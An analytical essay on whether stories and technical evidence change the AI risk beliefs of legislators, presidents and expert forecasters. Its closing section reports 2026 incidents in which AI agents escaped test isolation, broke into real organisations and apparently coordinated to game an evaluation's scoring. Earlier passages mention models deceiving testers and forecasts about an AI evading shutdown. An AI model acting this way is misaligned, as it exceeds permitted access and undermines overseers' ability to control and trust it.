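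Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the background email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and narratives increased it by 34%. The ethics and competition versions did equally well, regardless of legislators' party.

These percentages are relative to the control group. If 5% of offices had engaged with the background email, for example, the figures would be 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for narratives. If the offices were split evenly among the three kinds of email, that gap of 0.3 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The experiment therefore supports the claim that stories attract roughly as much attention as expert information, but not that they attract more.

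In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff call the narratives "at least as persuasive as expert information". Random assignment justifies a causal claim only about attention, because nobody asked the legislators how likely they thought any harm was, before or after the email. A legislator might click on a story because it worries her, because she has to vote on a bill next week, or because she thinks it is false and wants to be ready for constituents who believe it. In many offices, the person who clicked was probably an aide.

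The narratives also differed from the stories Huang and Clark complain about, because Williams's arrest was real and neither email described machines taking over. The experiment shows that a concrete case can compete with a fact sheet for a busy office's attention, but not that science fiction shapes AI policy.

Offices engaged more with both the narratives and the expert information in states with less experience of AI legislation and in states with more professional legislatures, which have longer sessions and more staff. Legislators may be easiest to interest when a subject is new to them and their offices have time to read the email. But Schiff and Schiff could not randomly assign experience or staffing, so other differences between states could explain these patterns.

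A story's effect on policymakers' attention can depend on whose story it is. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials at Penn State, each involving 5,946 to 11,212 emails to federal and state policymakers about drug and alcohol use. Policymakers clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender described her own experience or her reasons for studying the subject. When she told someone else's story, they opened and answered fewer of the emails and clicked on the fact sheet less often. Elizabeth Long, who led the research, suspects that other people's stories seem inauthentic.

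By that reasoning, the email about Williams should have failed, since the think tank was telling someone else's story. But the Penn State team had chosen recipients who already championed the issue and may have heard many similar stories. Policymakers' response to a story seems to depend on who tells it and how familiar they are with the subject, so a result from one campaign may not apply to the next.

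Outside experiments, public conversation also seems to influence what politicians talk about. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets on AI with 1,477 tweets from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Congress tended to talk more about AI after the public did, and this was the strongest such relationship among the three groups.

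More public discussion of AI's economic side predicted more discussion of it in Congress, but the same was not true of AI's ethical implications. Schiff warns that this method supports only limited causal claims. An impressive new product could set off public discussion first and congressional discussion a week later, even if no politician had read any tweets. The data also predate ChatGPT and, like clicks, measure only attention.

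### Do officials change their minds?

Research on other subjects has measured what officials believe or want, not just what they notice. Much of it suggests that officials respond to information much as other people do. The usual evidence for this is Kertzer's collection of paired experiments, in which few effects differed significantly between political elites and the public.

Guntermann and Lenz found that the result depends partly on which comparisons are counted. When they removed placebos and non-political questions and combined similar treatments, 90 comparisons remained, and elites and the public differed significantly in 21 of them (23%, up from 12%). In the 30 comparisons where the treatment significantly affected elites, the groups differed in 19. These figures don't give the direction of the differences, so they don't show that elites are harder to influence. But it is still unsafe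 to assume that a story that moves the public will move a minister equally.

Guntermann and Lenz also found that, among participants who had received no treatment, the political decisions and attitudes of elites and the public were closely correlated (0.87, where 1 is a perfect match). *Elitism versus Populism*, a book of experiments on American democracy, similarly reports little difference between politicians and the public in undemocratic attitudes. Holding office does not seem to change how people think, although neither comparison involved AI.

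Officials can learn from experts. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), Nathan Lee surveyed local and state policymakers in the US and showed them established research findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats, but officials' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence in both cases.

Information can also influence what legislators do. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, about an experiment he ran while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills, chosen at random from 16 real ones. Legislators were more likely to support a bill if he had briefed them on it. This is a stronger test than a survey because legislators were taking public positions on real bills, but it measured policy preferences rather than risk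 estimates, and the briefings were mostly information rather than stories.

Changing someone's belief does not always change the policy they prefer. Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how much their constituents struggle financially, but that correcting the mistake hardly changed the politicians' opinions, according to another Niskanen Center interview.

Politicians also tend to read evidence in a way that suits them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The Living Library, a digest of governance research, describes a set of experiments in which Martin Baekgaard and colleagues tested 954 Danish politicians. The politicians saw performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and had to decide which had done better, a question with only one correct answer. When labels identified one supplier as public and the other as private, the politicians' views about privatisation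 affected how well they read the figures.

Politicians relied more on their existing attitudes when they received more evidence, although Baekgaard and colleagues had expected the extra evidence to weaken this bias. Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that attempts to reduce the bias worked less well on politicians than on the public. When politicians had to justify their judgements, they relied more on their attitudes and less on the information. Justifying positions is a large part of politicians' work, so they may be unusually good at defending what they already think.

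These results are compatible with Lee's. He told officials what experts had concluded, whereas the Danish politicians had to interpret the figures themselves. People can also move towards the evidence on average while still reading it with a bias. The judges who ignored their politics when interpreting a statute could rely on a shared professional method, which politicians usually lack.

AI risk may be more like the Danish task than like Lee's. Experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe, so an official can side with Hinton or LeCun depending on what she already believes. She could interpret stories the same way, seeing *The Terminator* as a warning if she distrusts technology companies and as a joke if she doesn't. If so, films would mostly reinforce the differences between policymakers. An experiment that reported only the average change could miss this effect because shifts in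 opposite directions would cancel out.

### Party, colleagues and lobbyists

Surveys give some idea of what else influences officials' views of AI. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff followed up the email experiment by inviting 7,355 state legislators to take a survey (*How New Issues Become Polarized*). Offices in 44 states responded, 129 in all, for a response rate of about 2%.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
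|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer less formal government oversight | 33% | 53% |

*State legislators' views of AI in late 2021 and early 2022. From Jacobson and colleagues.*

Legislators in the two parties were about equally concerned but wanted different remedies. The survey included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-percentage-point gap over formal regulation is more than three standard errors from zero. The six-point gap in concern is less than one standard error from zero, but a moderate difference is still possible. Legislators did not estimate a probability in any of these questions.

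A story that makes legislators in both parties more concerned may still leave them disagreeing about what to do. Party seems to influence that choice more than concern does, although the survey shows only a correlation, and people who already distrust government regulation tend to join the Republican Party.

Legislators also differed over whom to listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while both parties on average placed academic researchers second out of seven groups on ethical and social questions. These rankings reflect whose advice legislators think they should take, so they can't show whether films like *The Terminator* influenced them.

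Jacobson and colleagues also examined how states passed some of the first AI laws. In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents called this a theoretical problem. The supporters then emphasised that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and the Republican-controlled legislature passed the bill unanimously.

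A new story about the problem seems to have changed votes here, but the legislature had also removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, so members who had objected to the original bill were voting on a weaker one. In Colorado, a bill on insurance algorithms passed on a party-line vote in 2021, with no academics among the witnesses. A year later, a bill on facial recognition won more Republican support after six academics had backed it. The second bill dealt mainly with police and schools instead of private insurers, and that could explain the extra support just as well as the academics' backing.

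Views can shift quickly while an issue is new. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Most local officials supported government oversight of AI. Support was stronger and more consistent among Democrats, but among Republicans it grew to a majority between the two surveys. Officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

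The change among Republicans shows that opinions were not fixed, but the surveys can't show what changed them. Between the two waves, officials could try ChatGPT for themselves, read about its mistakes and see Hinton on television warning about extinction.

Colleagues may also influence legislators. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), Democratic state lawmakers from across the country share bill language and notes on industry lobbying in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". Political committees funded by the AI industry are also spending record sums against state candidates who favour tougher rules. A legislator deciding whether to introduce an AI bill can therefore get a draft from colleagues, but may lose her seat for sponsoring it. If she introduces the bill after reading an alarming book about AI, that does not show that the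 book was the reason.

### When a film reaches a president

Unlike the surveys, historical cases can show what a particular leader watched or read and what he did next. However, they are weaker evidence of causation.

The best evidence for an effect is Ronald Reagan's response to *WarGames* (1983), a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

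In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. Nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that he had taken an interest in the subject before seeing the film, so the film very probably explains why he asked the question when he did. It is less clear whether the film explains the directive. Specialists inside the government had worried about the problem for years, and in the summer of 1983 the public learned that a group of young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computer systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. News of the break-ins might have led to a directive even without the film, though perhaps a later one.

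The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had been warning about insecure networks since the 1960s. Reagan thus received a specialist's warning through the film, and then had the military check it. The directive dealt with unauthorised access to computers, but not with the film's other danger, a machine that can't tell a simulated war from a real one, which is closer to today's arguments about AI.

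*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had a clearer effect on Reagan's feelings than on his policy. He watched it in October 1983, before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". This is better evidence than most because he recorded it at the time and for himself. But in the same entry he concluded that the country had to keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, and he had held both views for years.

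Other events are enough to explain the two changes that people often credit to *The Day After*: Reagan's more conciliatory language about the Soviet Union in January 1984 and the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. In the autumn of 1983, when he saw the film, Reagan also received a sobering briefing on the Pentagon's plans for nuclear war, and intelligence later suggested that a NATO exercise that November had frightened Soviet leaders. The treaty also needed a willing partner, whom Reagan found only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. The film may have made the briefing more vivid, but Reagan's diary does not record any change in how likely he thought war was.

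In the best-known case involving AI, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), in which the villain is an AI that has escaped human control. When Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen the film at Camp David and that, if he hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards.

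Biden had been concerned about AI for months. He had joined a White House meeting with the heads of leading AI companies in May, and by 21 July, nine days after the film reached American cinemas, the White House had announced that it was preparing an executive order. The film may have made him more worried or more impatient, but it can't have started work on the order. Reed also mentioned that Biden had seen AI-generated images of himself and had learned about voice cloning, so real technology contributed to his concern. The story about the film also came from an aide speaking to reporters on the day of a policy launch, when such an anecdote is good publicity.

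In May 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between American and Chinese AI companies can end with human extinction. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and gain control of the technology.

In February 2025, Vance had told an international summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. After he read the scenario, the administration continued to favour rapid development, and in July it published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*. *AI 2027* got the attention of one of the most powerful people in the country, but there is no sign that it changed the policy he supported. His uncertainty about a pause might reflect the scenario, or he might have given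 the same answer in January, and nobody has a probability estimate from him for either date.

Bill Clinton's response to *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 novel about a terrorist with an engineered virus, resembles Reagan's response to *WarGames*. Judith Miller and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 1998 that the book so alarmed Clinton that he asked intelligence experts to judge its credibility. He later sought more money for biological defence. But he already had strong reasons to worry, since a Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and defectors had revealed a huge Soviet programme to make biological weapons.

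In each of these cases, the story may plausibly have affected attention or concern, but other causes could explain the policy. The cases are also a biased sample, because journalists and historians remember the film a president watched before he acted but have little reason to record the many he watched before doing nothing. Reagan saw hundreds of films during his presidency. To estimate how often films influenced him, a historian would have to start with the full list of screenings and look for changes in what he asked his advisers, instead of working back from a policy to a film.

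### Does science fiction distort AI policy?

People who think that science fiction distorts AI policy claim that decades of films about rebellious machines have made such a rebellion seem more likely than the evidence warrants. They also claim that this leads to damaging mistakes, such as a pause that governments find hard to lift because voters have grown used to it, or a licensing scheme that keeps small companies out. Huang made both claims when warning Washington in July 2026.

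Hoes and Gilardi found that alarming headlines raise the public's concern about catastrophe, and public discussion of AI seems to influence what Congress discusses. Politicians could respond to voters' fears even if they didn't share them. In that case, a film would affect policy without changing any policymaker's risk estimate, and a survey of legislators' beliefs would not detect this effect.

Early AI laws show little sign that films shaped policymakers' priorities. The measures that Jacobson and colleagues examined dealt with bail, job interviews, insurance prices and facial recognition, although Skynet had by then been famous for over 30 years. The dangers that local officials expected in 2022 and 2023 were mostly just as ordinary. If films strongly influenced priorities, rogue AI would probably have appeared on the agenda earlier. Interest in the most advanced systems has since grown,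 but so have their abilities, and the incidents of 2026 gave officials reasons to worry that did not come from fiction.

Defenders of these stories reply that drawing attention to a danger is useful when the danger is real. Their best example is *WarGames*, because military computers really were vulnerable and the specialists who knew it had failed to interest a president. The example shows that a story can help, but not that stories about AI do. A film about an imaginary threat could have been just as gripping, but Vessey's answer depended on facts about computers that the film could not change.

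That suggests a practical test of whether a story has distorted a policy. If the story prompts officials to ask a question, as stories did for Reagan and Clinton, and they act on what they learn from people with relevant knowledge, it has affected only the timing and order of their work. If they adopt the story's remedy without asking, or keep the policy after learning that the answer is no, the story has replaced evidence. The test is harder to apply to extinction risk from AI, because a policymaker who asks today's experts will get answers ranging from 0% to almost 100%, and she may pick the one that fits the film she remembers.

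Stories could also distort policy by leaving out some risks. Legislators have limited time, and Schiff and Schiff's results suggest that they give less of it to messages with neither a story nor a fact sheet. Wrongful arrests and killer robots make good stories, but a gradual loss of human influence over the economy has no villain or climax, and sudden extinction makes a poor film, as Bostrom noted. If either is a serious danger, policymakers who rely on stories to decide what to ask about may learn of it late.

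## How much does technical evidence move expert estimates?

New technical evidence seems to change AI researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive much more than their estimates of how dangerous it will be. AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimates of the risk of extinction stayed the same.

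| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment (median) | 5% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI causes the same outcome (median) | 10% | 10% |
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run impact (mean) | 14% | 9% |

*Forecasts in two rounds of ESPAI. From Grace and colleagues.*

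The fall from 14% to 9% in the last row is too large to be sampling error. The question had 559 respondents in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, so the fall would be about three standard errors even if everyone had answered 0% or 100%, which would make the averages as imprecise as possible. But Grace and colleagues found that the mean probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so researchers had moved towards the middle of the scale and not simply become more hopeful.

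Researchers can change their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive without changing their estimates of how dangerous it would be, because a model passing an exam is evidence of what machines can do now, but says little about how much more capable machines would behave. An earlier date also adds little to the total risk if a researcher already expected HLMI to arrive eventually. Suppose she thinks HLMI has a 90% chance of ever being built and, if built, a 6% chance of causing extinction, so her risk estimate is 5.4%. If she sees ChatGPT and decides that HLMI is 95% likely and will come 13 years sooner, her estimate rises only to 5.7%.

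Other beliefs about AI progress were just as stable. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Such a sudden acceleration would add to the danger because people would have little time to correct mistakes.

### Did researchers respond to the models or to the coverage?

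ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public warnings of 2023 all arrived in the 14 months between the two surveys. No group of researchers had used the models without also seeing the news, so ESPAI can't separate the effect of technical evidence from that of publicity.

The pattern of answers is weak evidence that the new models mattered more than the warnings. The warnings were about danger, but the answers that changed were the dates, and the new models were direct evidence about those. However, much of the coverage of ChatGPT was about how fast AI was improving, so it could have moved the dates too.

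However, when Grace and colleagues asked when AI would manage 32 specific tasks, the average date moved only one year earlier. Researchers gave earlier dates for 21 tasks and later ones for 11. Technical evidence should bear most directly on concrete tasks like these, yet the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Part of the reason is that researchers expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left less room for change. But a general feeling that AI was speeding up, whether it came from the models or the newspapers, would also have the largest effect on the vaguest questions.

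The earlier surveys raise a similar doubt. From 2016 to 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, even though GPT-3 came out in between and impressed many specialists. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have been better evidence than GPT-3, or researchers, like everyone else, may respond more to progress when it is widely discussed.

Anyone with the anonymised responses could test this by sorting the tasks by how much the new models had improved at them. If researchers were responding to technical evidence, their predicted dates for writing and programming should have shifted much more than their dates for folding laundry. General publicity about AI would be more likely to shift all the dates.

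In the fourth survey, taken in December 2024, the 50% date for HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042. This time the median estimate of extinction risk also doubled, though that probably overstates the shift. By then researchers had published experiments in which AI models deceived their testers, which is evidence about danger as well as ability. The timing suggests these experiments may have raised the risk estimate, but so much else happened that year that the survey can't show whether they did.

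### Eight weeks of argument

Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute show in more detail how individuals change their estimates. In the first, a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

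Some critics thought the two sides had not engaged with each other enough, so the second project used fewer people and gave them more time. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance on what evidence would settle the matter. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a peer-reviewed version later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

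Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All 11 had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

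For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, usually with a moderator, where each person had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, both far longer than Field's readings or the evening at Harvard took.

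An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, their estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Measured in Yudkowsky's bits of evidence, the gap narrowed from about 8.4 to 7.7.

Even this small change may have had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of "the shift in public consciousness". Alarming publicity seems to have lowered these three people's estimates because it led them to expect society to do more about the danger. If many researchers reacted the same way, that could help explain why ESPAI's extinction estimates did not rise in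 2023.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what the participants would have thought without the debate. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose people with extreme views, and people who give extreme answers tend to give slightly more moderate ones when asked again. The results may not apply to ordinary machine-learning researchers, since few if any took part. Most of the sceptics were professional generalists, and the concerned group were mostly people who already worked on AI risk.

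Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. In a survey at the end, each side could describe the other's main arguments fairly well. However, a reader pointed out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the sceptics' summary left out at least one of the concerned participants' arguments, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

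Stubbornness of this kind also occurs in debates outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### How much is a finding worth?

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to name events before 2030 that would change their minds. A useful event has to be reasonably likely and change people's minds substantially if it happens. The researchers combined these two criteria by calculating each event's value of information (VOI), which measures how much a person expects to learn from finding out whether it occurs.

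In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if that happens she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her two possible future estimates must average 20%, weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise she would already expect to change her mind in a particular direction, and should do so now. If *x* is her estimate in the case where no AI shows this ability, then

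0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%

so *x* is about 15.7%. The next step is to measure how large each change would be:

D(new, old) = new × log(new/old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new)/(1 − old))

D is how much more accurate Alice would expect the new estimate to be than the old one, using a standard score that rewards forecasters for giving high probabilities to what actually happens. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.00797 for a move from 20% to 28% and 0.00267 for a move from 20% to 15.7%. The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

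VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of about 0.217 to Alice. The evidence about shutdown therefore has roughly 2% of that value, which is similar to the value of the best questions the concerned group found.

Some dramatic events have zero value of information because they would not change a forecaster's risk estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data page gives the example of Eve, a sceptic who put the risk at 3%. She saw a 15% chance that AI would play a major part in the costliest cyberattacks and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people. If both happened, her risk estimate would still be 3%.

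An expert can be open-minded and still expect evidence to change her estimate very little. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise her estimate to 1%, because her possible later estimates would then average more than 0.1%. Anyone very confident must expect most evidence to confirm her view.

### What would change their minds?

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
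|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| AI drives the worst cyberattacks, and a cyberattack harms at least 100 people | 10% | 0.12% | 20% | 21% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
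| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| The median superforecaster's risk estimate reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |

*Median answers in the adversarial collaboration. "Risk" is the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The starting medians were 0.1% for sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. From Rosenberg and colleagues.*

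If evaluators found that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world, the median sceptic would raise their risk estimate tenfold. A theoretical solution to alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend) would not change the sceptics' estimates, but would cut the concerned group's from 25% to 2%.

Evidence that AI was merely more capable had little effect on either side's risk estimates. Even if AI solved a famous mathematical problem, the median sceptic would barely react, and the median concerned participant would put the risk at 20%, compared with about 24% if it didn't. This fits the ESPAI results, in which researchers changed their predicted dates for AI milestones in response to better models, or to the coverage of them, but did not change their extinction estimates.

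Each group said it would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. This could be tribal loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted these people's reasoning. If a respected colleague halves her estimate, she has probably learned something important. Either motive would produce the same answers, so the study can't show which one participants had.

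No single event would bring the groups much closer together. The most promising was the test of whether an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but it would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Most of that change would come from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if the test found no such abilities.

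These are predictions about how people would react, and Gates's follow-up suggested that such predictions are not always accurate. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions.

The groups disagreed more deeply about what happens after AI becomes very capable. They gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the risk at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

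Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to think that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments are often wrong. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to many large mammals. Both assumptions resemble cultural narratives, one about gradual progress and one about a powerful newcomer. Both also rest on real history, so the resemblance is no reason to dismiss them. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the influence of such "stories" within each group as a topic for future research.

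### How did the earlier forecasts fare?

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to the Institute's September 2025 review of the tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%.

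The experts did better, though neither group did well. Being better at predicting exam results doesn't necessarily make the experts better at predicting extinction, so this doesn't show that they are right to see more danger. The Institute leaves open how much a group's success with short-term forecasts should count when judging its estimates for 2100. There is no sign yet that superforecasters who got the Olympiad wrong have raised their risk estimates because of it.

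*Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys repeatedly. Surveying the same people should make it easier to see who changes their mind, whereas ESPAI contacts a different sample each time.

The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, even though superforecasters had been more cautious than experts about AI progress in 2022.

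These dates are later than ESPAI's 2042, even though HLMI includes physical tasks. But the panel has different members and answered a different question, and wording alone can move such forecasts by decades, so the later dates don't show that experts have become less impressed by AI since 2024. In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the Institute said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. If so, technical evidence has moved experts' dates less than it should have.

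For the 80% figure, panellists predicted what other panellists would say, which may differ from what they believe themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded an earlier result for this reason after a critic complained. It had said that the average expert gave a "rapid" AI progress scenario a 23% probability. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will judge in 2030 that AI most resembles that scenario.

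### Why did Hinton and Bengio change their minds?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known AI researchers to have publicly said that they became much more worried about AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, so they understood the technology well. Both explained their reasons in 2023, within months of changing their minds, which makes their accounts more reliable than researchers' memories of novels they read as children.

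Hinton first changed his estimate of when machines would become smarter than people. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He explained to *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 knew far more than any person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, which suggested to him that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. He also noted that many copies of a digital model can learn separately and share what they learn at once, which people can't do.

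The first reason is technical evidence, since it depends on what GPT-4 could do. The second had been true of neural networks for decades, but Hinton seems to have given it more weight once he saw how well the models worked.

Hinton's risk estimate came later and is less closely tied to any test result. In December 2024, he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years, compared with his earlier figure of 10%. He explained that people had never had to deal with anything more intelligent than themselves. He has also said that his own estimate is above 50%, but that he quotes a lower figure because other people he knows are less worried. Like the participants in the adversarial collaboration, he considers his colleagues' opinions, and his published P(doom) depends on whether he adjusts for them.

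Bengio told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. That month he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%.

Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for years, partly from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), but they seemed too remote to affect his work until ChatGPT made them seem urgent. He has also written about the psychological side of his change of mind, including his fears for his children and grandchild. Those fears, though not evidence about AI, may have led him to take the evidence more seriously or made it harder for him to weigh calmly.

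This testimony shows what Hinton and Bengio believe persuaded them, but not whether they would have reached the same conclusions without the publicity, the conversations with worried colleagues or the stories they already knew. Neither seems to have published a risk estimate before 2023, so it is also impossible to say how much their estimates changed.

LeCun saw the same models and was not persuaded. He doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, so their success gives him less reason to expect it sooner or to worry about what comes next. The three men had very similar technical knowledge and evidence, yet their risk estimates range from zero to more than 50%. Evidence about capabilities therefore can't determine a risk estimate without further assumptions about how AI works and what goals it will have. Stories could influence those assumptions, but so could decades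 of research experience.

### Did the break-ins of 2026 change anyone's estimate?

The AI hacking incidents of 2026 should be a better test because they are evidence of how AI systems behave when they escape their limits. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests since April.

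The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had asked for real-world demonstrations, and their 2023 answers give some idea of how they should respond to these incidents. Breaking into a company falls short of the demonstration that would have impressed them most, in which an AI copies itself, acquires resources and evades shutdown. METR concluded that the agents' behaviour seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation scored them. The attack also wouldn't satisfy the question about cyberattacks, which required at least 100 deaths or injuries, and even an attack that did would have changed the sceptics' estimates little.

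The closest match is the question about developers trying to disable an AI after it seeks power, because Rosenberg and colleagues counted autonomous hacking as power-seeking. OpenAI contained its agents and later paused some of its training, but it is debatable whether that counts as trying to disable or destroy a system. If it does, the participants' earlier answers imply that neither group should have changed its mind very much, with the estimated risk rising from 0.1% to 0.2% for the median sceptic and from 25% to 30% for the median concerned participant.

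No published expert or official survey appears to compare risk estimates from before and after the incidents, so nobody has yet shown whether the incidents changed them. ESPAI's most recent results date from December 2024, and the Institute's experts answered in April and May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure. Asking the same experts before and after such an event would show whether their estimates had changed, but not whether the change came from the evidence or from headlines about AI that had "gone rogue". Separating the two would require the comparison of plain and alarming texts proposed earlier.

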